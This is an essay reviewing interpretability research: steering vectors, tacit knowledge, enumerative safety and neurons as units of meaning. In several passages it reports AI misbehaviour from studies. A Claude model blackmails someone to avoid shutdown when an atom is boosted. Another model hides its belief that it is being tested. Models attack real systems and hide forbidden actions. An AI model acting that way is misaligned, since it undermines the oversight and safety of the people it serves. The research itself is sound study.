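People also steer models with directions that don't come from a dictionary. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built their directions by averaging the difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models. Some behaviours hardly changed. The effect also varied widely from one question to the next, and in several sets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

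One reader of Smith's post took these experiments as slight evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis. The paper also offers other explanations. The datasets may have been poor, or what people call one behaviour may be several separate things in the model. Steering worked better for some answer formats than others, such as when the desired answer was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the formats when building the vectors.

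*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is reliable when the activation differences for individual examples point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are well separated along the average difference. Behaviours that are hard to steer lack both properties, even with different training prompts. A single direction therefore approximates these behaviours poorly, but each could be either several features or one feature with a more complicated shape.

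Steering can also fail because the researcher applies it at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the output matrix to the activations at each layer and counted how often this gave the right answer. Across 24 simple concepts in five models, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well the concept could be steered. For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a small trained network predicted the next item from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B with 91% accuracy. The output matrix gave no correct answers before layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had no effect.

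A concept can therefore be present at a layer even if adding a vector there doesn't change the output as intended. The concept may still have a direction, since later layers can use directions that the output matrix doesn't.

A label for a single atom would also leave out how close the atom is to its neighbours in the dictionary. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that this closeness partly predicts how strongly one has to steer with the atom to get a given effect. The result is modest, and the relationship weakens in later layers.

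### Clearer than the alternatives

Defenders can reply that monosemanticity comes in degrees. Smith accepts that an atom can be closer to having a single meaning than a neuron is. Ronge and colleagues found a good example in layer 18 of Llama, an atom active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. An atom like this is useful even if its label has a few exceptions, because a researcher can learn much less from an unlabelled list of activations.

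This is a good defence of using sparse autoencoders to find things to test. It is a weaker defence of the strong feature hypothesis, which requires every label to be right. Someone searching a catalogue for dangerous atoms has to trust the labels of the atoms they decide not to examine.

Goel and colleagues tested several atoms related to desperation that had similar top texts and promoted tokens. In the test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refused to do. Turning up one atom made the model blackmail the person, but turning up the others did not. That atom's connections had suggested acting on desperation, while the other atoms seemed to be about discussing it. The top texts alone would not have given a researcher much reason to single out that atom.

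## Knowledge that no feature stores

Even a complete catalogue with correct labels could leave out some of a model's knowledge, because the model might not store that knowledge as a variable. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation" in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). On that assumption, a system must contain a part that encodes each piece of its knowledge, as a cell in a spreadsheet encodes a price. An atom that stands for a feature is an encoding of this kind, so the strong feature hypothesis makes the same assumption about neural networks.

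### Rules that nothing looks up

Suppose a chess player has memorised the sentence "a knight moves two squares in a straight line and then one square to the side". To use it, the player has to recall the sentence at the right moment, recognise a knight, and work out which squares the sentence allows. If each step required another memorised rule, applying that rule would require more rules, without end. Eventually, the player must be able to do the right thing without consulting anything. Picturing the board doesn't solve this, since choosing a move on an imagined board is about as hard as choosing one on a real board.

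Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. The system behaves in accordance with it, but no part of the system encodes it. He distinguishes it from explicit knowledge, which some part encodes, and from implicit knowledge, which follows logically from explicit knowledge. Someone who has memorised that Paris is in France and that France is in Europe knows implicitly that Paris is in Europe. Smith suggests that a network could tacitly know how knights move, through a collection of circuits and rough rules that together produce legal moves.

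The regress shows that every system has some tacit knowledge, but not how much. A computer can follow a chess rulebook even if only its basic operations, such as adding and comparing numbers, are tacit. Similarly, a defender of the strong feature hypothesis could accept the regress and still claim that a language model stores every intermediate result as an atom, and that only the steps between them are tacit.

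The idea of tacit knowledge can also seem too broad. A paper aeroplane flies in accordance with the laws of aerodynamics, but nobody would say that it knows them. In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer says that a rival's chess program believes in getting its queen out early, although nothing in the program encodes that goal. The programmer could mean only that the program behaves as if it had the goal. The programmer could also mean that the program contains information about when to move the queen, and that this information helps explain how it plays even though no part of the program states it. The first reading would be enough to raise a safety concern, since a model that only behaves as if it wanted to deceive people would still mislead them.

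Elena Spitzer, who defends Dennett's distinction, argues that AI research should shift its attention from using explicit representations to creating and using tacit ones. Smith, by contrast, worries that researchers may already have built systems full of tacit knowledge while looking only for the explicit kind.

### Why AlphaZero prefers a move

Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, with a search through possible continuations. The invented numbers below show how the search can change the network's initial estimate. Each is the program's estimated chance of winning.

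| Move | Straight after the move | If the opponent gives reply 1 | If the opponent gives reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth 0.60 and B only 0.30, even though B looks better at first glance. (AlphaZero averages over many continuations, but it spends more of its search on strong replies, so the effect is similar.) The program now has a number for each move and a variable for its choice, but none of these encodes the reason for the choice, which might be that B loses a bishop ten moves later. Smith argues that if the program chose A because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result, the reasons may not be explicit anywhere except in the system as a whole.

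Someone who saved the entire search could trace B's low value back to the reply that refutes it. So tacit knowledge can sometimes be explained by following the computation, though not by reading a variable. AlphaZero also has explicit knowledge, since one can read the strength of some positions directly from its network.

Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. He uses AlphaZero to prove that a capable system can have tacit knowledge, which is a much weaker claim than saying language models have a lot of it.

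One reader of Smith's post suggested that the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge might depend on how hard a function is for a network to learn. Smith replied that it depends on how a system does a task, not on how difficult the task is. An explicit rule, a search and a neural network might all rank the same moves in the same order, so a model's success at a task doesn't reveal whether its knowledge is tacit or explicit.

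### Goals without a goal variable

Many animals act as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Many separate behaviours combine to serve that goal, and Smith points out that the animals don't need to encode it anywhere. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. It has something like a variable for recent concentration, but none for the location of the food, let alone for its number of descendants.

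Under some definitions of "representation", the bacterium doesn't represent its goal at all. Smith accepts that as a choice of words. But the bacterium still pursues the goal quite well, so a search limited to representations would miss something important about it.

Another reader wondered whether anyone could build a toy model in which some knowledge is only tacit. A simple one has two robots on a five-by-five grid. Robot 1 stores the coordinates of a target, the top right corner, and always steps towards it, going right before it goes up. Robot 2 stores a response for each square: stop in the top right corner, step up in the rest of the rightmost column, and step right everywhere else. The two robots behave identically.

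Sending Robot 1 to the bottom left corner requires changing two numbers, but sending Robot 2 there by the shortest route requires changing all 25 responses. A complete list of Robot 2's variables would contain its position and its next step, both correctly labelled, but no target. The target is explicit in Robot 1 and tacit in Robot 2. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by looking for a small edit that redirects the robot from every square.

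Even Robot 1's target could be missing from a dictionary. If the target never changes, it adds the same vector to every activation, and a sparse autoencoder can store that vector in its decoder's fixed offset instead of in an atom. The same could happen with a goal that a language model has in every conversation, because an autoencoder's atoms represent what varies between activations.

Whether a goal is explicit often makes little difference to predicting behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as though it had suitable beliefs and goals. Anyone can predict a calculator's answers by assuming it does arithmetic, without knowing how its circuits store numbers. This strategy would work equally well for both robots.

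### Circuits before features

In interpretability research, a circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together perform some task. Under the strong feature hypothesis, features come first and circuits connect them. Smith suggests that circuits could come first instead and perform the computation, with features sometimes being their byproducts.

For example, two networks could both store whether a text is Arabic along a single direction, because later layers need that result, but recognise the language in quite different ways. Their knowledge of Arabic would then differ only in the steps that lead up to this atom. A third network might have no Arabic atom, if its later layers responded directly to the individual clues.

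Smith also mentions accomplished musicians who never learned to read music. Their playing follows music theory, but it would be odd to expect their minds to contain a separate representation for every concept in the theory.

In his later review of the post, he stood by this part more firmly than most other parts. He argued that researchers should study functions to understand representations, rather than the reverse, because functions give representations their meaning. Starting with features has a practical advantage, since an autoencoder can produce millions of atoms automatically. A circuit is harder to find without first choosing its parts, although methods that decompose a network's weights try to do this.

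Linear probes can make it harder to tell when a model computes a feature. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes a vision model with detectors for dog snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a detector for dog heads in the next. A linear probe on the earlier layer will find a direction that predicts dog heads accurately, because it can add up the outputs of the snout, fur and eye detectors. But Olah thinks it may be wrong to say that this layer already has a dog-head feature, because the model doesn't combine the parts until the next layer. The probe would then make information spread across several features look like one explicit variable.

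### Evidence from language models

Arithmetic offers some of the best evidence for knowledge spread over many parts of a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models do simple sums. They found neurons that each respond to a rough numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a general algorithm or simply recalling memorised sums.

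An invented example shows how this can give an exact answer. For 47 + 35, suppose one neuron adds one point to answers from 75 to 90, another adds one to answers that end in 2, and a third adds one to even numbers. The correct answer, 82, scores highest with three points, even though no single neuron computes the sum. The answers 72 and 84 get two points each, and 85 gets one.

This is evidence that the model's knowledge of the rule for addition is tacit. It doesn't show that the model lacks features for the variables involved, since "the answer ends in 2" is an ordinary feature with a clear label. The result is also compatible with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, because neurons that read positions on the helix could look like separate heuristics for ranges and last digits. In that case, the model would represent the numbers explicitly, but its knowledge of how to combine them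 would be tacit.

Weaker evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who failed to find linear maps for rare relations, such as company and chief executive, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Lee and colleagues' survey records this result as "representation not found". It also reports that Park and colleagues found linear structure in Llama 2 7B for gender, plurals and translation, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

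A missing map may simply mean that the model doesn't know the facts. If it does know them, it could store each company and its chief executive as a separate association in the weights. That is closer to a lookup table than to a tacit skill, and the model could still have atoms for every company and every person. Storing facts this way would also let a model name a London borough without its activations ever containing an atom for that fact, because the weights can connect the question to the name.

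The Othello model is probably a clearer case. It has directions for the state of each square, so it represents the board explicitly. The rule that a legal move must trap an opposing disc is the same in every game, and the model can apply it without having a variable for it. There are signs that the model uses shortcuts late in the game, which suggests that the rule may not have a single location in the network. But nobody has worked out the whole procedure, so the steps may be simpler and more explicit than they look.

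Other dispositions can depend on a single atom. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user wanted to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Steering against a single refusal atom brought it back to 93%.

The researchers also traced how this works. An attention head draws more heavily on an earlier token when the current token's "query" vector matches the earlier token's "key" vector. Here, harm-detection atoms affected the keys and the refusal atom affected the query, which together lowered the match with the correct answer. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have guessed that the tendency to withhold information was spread across the whole model.

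This case is evidence that complicated behaviour isn't always tacit. It also partly supports Smith's view of features as summaries, because the label "refusal" alone doesn't explain how the model ends up with the wrong letter, and that explanation came from tracing the circuit.

These results suggest that language models have tacit knowledge, mostly of procedures. There is much less evidence that they have goals or plans without representing them in explicit variables, which is the case that matters most for safety.

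### An experiment that doesn't depend on labels

If known atoms fail to explain some behaviour, the model might not be using atoms, or it might be using atoms that nobody can interpret. A reader of Smith's post argued that existing methods can't distinguish these possibilities. Another asked what experiment could, even in principle. One suggestion was to start with a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on human interpretation.

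Smith thought the possibilities could be distinguished. A structure that clearly performs some function in an algorithm but doesn't fit the form of an atom would be evidence against atoms, even if no one understood it. He gave the circle of weekdays as an example. He also thought tracing how atoms affect one another was a promising way to derive stronger predictions.

A reader then asked whether MLP blocks were already an obvious example, since their neurons apply a nonlinear function. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, although the toy models had suggested that such blocks might be doing something close to simple operations on atoms. The reader also pointed out that if everything is an atom but the steps between atoms can be arbitrarily nonlinear, the hypothesis is a fairly weak claim. The steps could then contain most of the model's knowledge.

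One experiment that needs no labels would keep the strength of every atom in an activation and replace the rest with the corresponding part of an activation from an unrelated text. If the model behaved as before on a wide range of inputs, the atoms would be sufficient, even if people couldn't interpret any of them. If its behaviour changed, something outside the dictionary would matter.

Success would be more informative than failure, because a dictionary could fail merely by lacking some atoms. Current dictionaries would probably fail, since adding their reconstruction error back improves the model's predictions. Even success wouldn't rule out tacit knowledge, because the experiment leaves the weights unchanged. Robot 2, for example, would pass because its only variables are its position and next step, but its target would still be missing from the list.

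### What a complete list could guarantee

Enumerative safety depends on the list of a model's features being more than a record of variables. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought listing every feature was the most promising route, because it would let researchers make claims about all of a model's basic units at once. The list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for.

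Olah explained that ordinary testing can't guarantee safety because it usually measures average performance on a known distribution of inputs, while a guarantee would have to cover the worst case, including unfamiliar inputs. He hoped that researchers could check a complete, finite set of features instead of every possible input. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it wouldn't work.

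Elhage and colleagues suggested checking that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, which might include those that determine what the model tells its user. They did not suggest checking that the model has no such feature at all, because they expected any model that understands the world to represent bad behaviour, as it must to follow the plot of a crime novel.

For that claim to guarantee that a model won't deceive people, three things have to be true:

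1. The list contains every variable that affects what the model tells people.
2. The labels are accurate enough to identify every variable that has to do with deception.
3. A model can't deceive anyone without using at least one of those variables.

Missing atoms cast doubt on the first condition, and misleading labels cast doubt on the second. Tacit knowledge casts doubt on the third, even if the list of atoms is complete and every label is accurate. Suppose a model used as a sales assistant has learned to agree with customers, to start with good news, and to leave out details that nobody asked about. Each habit could have its own atom with a harmless and accurate label. Together, the habits could regularly leave customers with false beliefs about a product's faults, even if no atom for deception was active.

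A defender could reply that this is misleading but not deliberate. To deceive someone deliberately, a model presumably has to track what is true and what the other person believes, and it may need explicit variables for both. This is a good reply, and it suggests that tacit representation is a bigger problem for detecting vague tendencies than for detecting careful plans. But an honest assistant also needs to track both, so finding those variables wouldn't distinguish it from a deceptive one, which could differ in how it uses them.

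Listing the connections between atoms as well would help. In principle, a complete list of variables and their effects on one another determines everything the model will do. But nobody could see what the model will do just by reading the list, in the same way that nobody can see whether White can force a win by reading the rules of chess. Dangerous behaviour might also depend on particular combinations of atoms, and the roughly 12 million working atoms in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 72 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups.

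Olah hoped that features would be organised, so that people could understand a huge list of them much as they understand a well-structured database. He gave the example of a family of neurons in a language model that varies by word and language, with each neuron responding to a given word in a given language. He also considered having AI systems check the features, though he worried about relying on one AI to judge whether another was safe. Either approach could make the list easier to examine, but neither would add a goal that the model doesn't store as a variable.

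### Finding bad behaviour without a guarantee

Smith distinguishes between proving that something exists and guaranteeing that it doesn't. Atoms can help a researcher find examples of worrying behaviour even if many goals are tacit. If an atom for planning to deceive a user is active, and steering against it stops the deception, the researcher has learned something useful, however much else the dictionary leaves out.

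Newer methods can also find examples without using atoms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They corroborated these findings with independent methods.

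Checking the descriptions with other methods matters because training doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand. Unlike a fixed list, a description can express a combination that has no atom. But the method still works from activations, so it may not reveal a disposition that exists only in the weights, and a description that doesn't mention deception doesn't guarantee that the model is honest.

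The two labs behind much of the work on sparse autoencoders have moved towards this more limited aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) reports that a team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

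Lindsey's reasons were mostly practical. Models have become better at reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the team needs to find out why. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability is well suited to studying.

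The shift is weak evidence for tacit representation, because the team would have had the same practical reasons to change course if a complete explanation in terms of atoms were possible but too slow to be useful. The shift does mean that much of Anthropic's current safety work no longer depends on a complete list of features.

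## Individual neurons as the units of meaning

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons looked unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. His earlier work had helped create the opposite impression. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI whose automatic labels worked for only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons.

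If individual neurons are the units of meaning, many of the problems with sparse autoencoder dictionaries matter less. Neurons are part of the network, so they don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, width or L0. Together they also account for an MLP block's output with no reconstruction error.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Lawrence Chan had earlier warned researchers against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it.

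One of Chan's examples involves no superposition at all. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, x and y, using neurons that can only add up their inputs and apply ReLU. It can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A few neurons can approximate each square with straight line segments. A neuron that helps compute (x + y)² responds when either x or y is large, so it looks polysemantic to someone who changes one input at a time. This happens even though the network has only two input variables and more than enough neurons for both.

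The researcher may also not know the concept. A commenter on Chan's post imagined a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. To someone who had never studied thermodynamics, it would seem to respond to two unrelated things, warmth and the mixing of two gases.

Chan still expected superposition to cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity that people observe. Cammarata now thinks it causes very little.

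### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* had presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata writes that he went back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time by his account, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might show. He decided that the neuron detects V shapes.

The new label also fits examples beyond the old ones. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

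The V shape may not fully explain what the neuron detects. When the original team generated images to activate it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which are oddly specific for a detector of pointed outlines. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Showing the network a plain drawing of a V would help settle how much the other features matter. If the drawing activated the neuron far less than a cat's face does, "V shape" would be only part of the right label.

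*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also reports that more than a hundred neurons in the same model, InceptionV1, detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share, so a car may activate a "dog" neuron because of its pose. This is a good argument against superposition in that circuit, since superposed information is useless unless something can separate it again. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

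Cammarata's experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are more informative, because they test what happens when a network is short of neurons. Superposition predicts that unrelated features will share a neuron, whereas ordinary generalisation predicts that each neuron will cover a broader concept. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has a neuron for each kind.

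Architecture made a large difference too. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were interpretable. He rates 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, that uses later improvements in how deep networks learn. Since the size didn't change, lack of room can't have been the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret. This may not carry over to language models, which have much more to represent than an image classifier does.

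*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and reports that those based on neurons are less complete and less interpretable than those based on the main directions in which its activations vary. Cammarata could attribute the different result to AlexNet's architecture, which is older than InceptionV1's, but we still shouldn't expect neurons to be the best units in every network.

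### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata calls the main cause of the remaining polysemanticity "recursive generalization". A neuron first learns one pattern, then a related one, then something related to that. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had watched neurons develop over training.

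Sometimes a neuron has a single meaning, but the connection between its inputs is hard to see. One neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to some base64 web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, and translating the Bengali led him back to "pr" as well.

Both theories allow a neuron to have several meanings, but they disagree about why those meanings occur together. Under superposition, the network combines features that rarely occur at the same time, so the combination can be arbitrary. Under recursive generalization, each meaning grows out of an earlier one, and this should be visible during training. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and found that they had developed meanings related to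 their earlier ones.

If the "iy" neuron still responds to a word such as "Riyadh", later layers receive the same signal from that word as from a home repair manual. Someone who had only the label "iy" wouldn't predict the response to the manual. The neuron's history explains why it responds to both, but by the standard that a short label must predict causes and effects, it has more than one meaning.

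Researchers may also find connections that play no role in the network. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that the connection is that Italy produces them all. The example is meant to encourage researchers to look harder, but with enough ingenuity they can find something in common in almost any list. The label is justified only if the neuron also responds to Italian products that weren't used to come up with it, and doesn't respond to a sports car from Japan.

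### One job per pole

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many current language models have two input directions, g and u, instead of one. For a vector x from the residual stream, the activation is

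$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, so the first factor works roughly as a gate that is either closed (near zero) or open. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is the product of the two factors and w is a fixed vector, so it adds a multiple of w at its positive pole and subtracts one at its negative pole.

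Counting poles makes neurons look more specialized than counting whole neurons does. A neuron that responds to football at one pole and to tax law at the other has two functions, but the audit would count it as two poles with one function each.

The figure also depends on how much weak activity is counted. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He warns that these samples were small, and says he included an overall score mainly because early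 reviewers wanted one.

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools and a different standard. In 2023, a short explanation had to account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Having one main meaning is probably an easier test, because a person can recognise what a neuron is mostly about without being able to predict how active it will be.

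### Predicting what neurons do

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks contains many smaller groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, for example, the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%.

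This shows that weak activations contribute little on average, which partly justifies focusing on strong ones when labelling a neuron, but it doesn't show whether the strong ones have a single meaning. It also weakens one argument for dictionaries, which is that they describe each input with fewer active units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder atoms, and had used the neurons to trace circuits.

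For the second test, Tigges and colleagues looked at what each neuron does in different contexts by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effect. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

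This is closer than a list of top texts to Smith's idea that an atom's meaning is its use. The number of modes still depends on how one divides the circuits into groups. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The researchers included random directions as baselines for this analysis because annotators had found patterns along random directions in BERT, and a pattern among a neuron's modes could mean just as little. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the low number would reflect the data or the way of grouping circuits and give no reason to prefer neurons. If neurons had far fewer modes, that would suggest that the network organises its computation around them.

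The third test asked whether a written description predicts a neuron's behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them, and a second model had to use those descriptions in three ways:

- Given a description, it could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activates the neuron or is random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activity token by token where the activity was high. Putting these predictions in place of the real activity recovered 73% of the damage that switching the neuron off had caused, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
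- It wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Comparing a neuron's active passages with random text is an easy test of a description. The misleading label "references to coffee", which another team found on an atom for words containing "coff", would probably do well on it, because few random passages mention coffins. Even a description with 95% accuracy produces many false alarms when the neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the description is wrong for 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. The description will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 4,995.

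The 73% figure is more impressive because it measures how well the descriptions capture the neuron's effect on the model's loss. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.12, and the best possible prediction would undo 0.10 of that increase, the descriptions would undo 0.073. The result covers only strong activations, though, so it can't show that a neuron's weak activity has the same meaning.

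Using a description to write text that strongly activates a neuron shows that the description covers something the neuron responds to, but not that it covers everything. For example, someone who knew only that the cat-and-car neuron responds to cats could pass this test.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still contribute the same information each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone did the work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap is at Anthropic.

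One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention this connection.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can only add multiples of one vector, so some consistency is inevitable, but that vector could have been a mixture. For example, a neuron that represented both cats and cars might add a vector that promotes both, and later layers would have to distinguish which was relevant. The low figure is evidence that this seldom happens.

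The result is weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The John neuron counts as consistent because the two answers share a name, although a hacking tool and a saint have little else in common. Describing neurons with words also works poorly for internal variables that have no word, such as Smith's loop counter. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it could miss exceptions in rare combinations.

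The study also addresses two other reasons for not treating neurons as units of meaning. The first is that representations seem to change from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second is that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore represent a London borough with several interpretable neurons, without having one neuron for the borough.

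Neurons also do reasonably well in practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder atoms have a similar record against linear probes. For steering, neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods and required no additional training.

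### Objections to "one meaning"

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The "iy" neuron supports his objection. If a neuron may have offshoots, and those may have offshoots of their own, almost any collection of meanings could count as one function. Cammarata replies that the exact count matters less than why the meanings share a neuron. That is a fair answer to whether networks pack concepts arbitrarily, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know everything a neuron responds to.

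Hyperdimensional quotes him going further and calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, but now thinks of them as control flow that controls what passes through a part of the network. A label like "lets medical terms through when the text is a joke" might describe such a neuron well, but it makes little sense unless you know what the neuron connects to, so it wouldn't satisfy the monosemanticity assumption.

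Nanda also worries that understanding parts of what neurons do won't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Both neurons would have accurate, harmless labels, but their combination would be dangerous.

The sparsity test has a similar weakness, because behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens barely affects average loss. If the weak activations contribute to such behaviour, removing them could look harmless in the test even though they matter for safety.

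Cammarata argues that a network should become easier to understand as more of its neurons are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of smaller pieces. He calls the most ambitious version of this argument highly speculative. Whether it works depends partly on how many neurons researchers have to follow at once.

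### More neurons per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports the smallest share of neurons the model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose substantially. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

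| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
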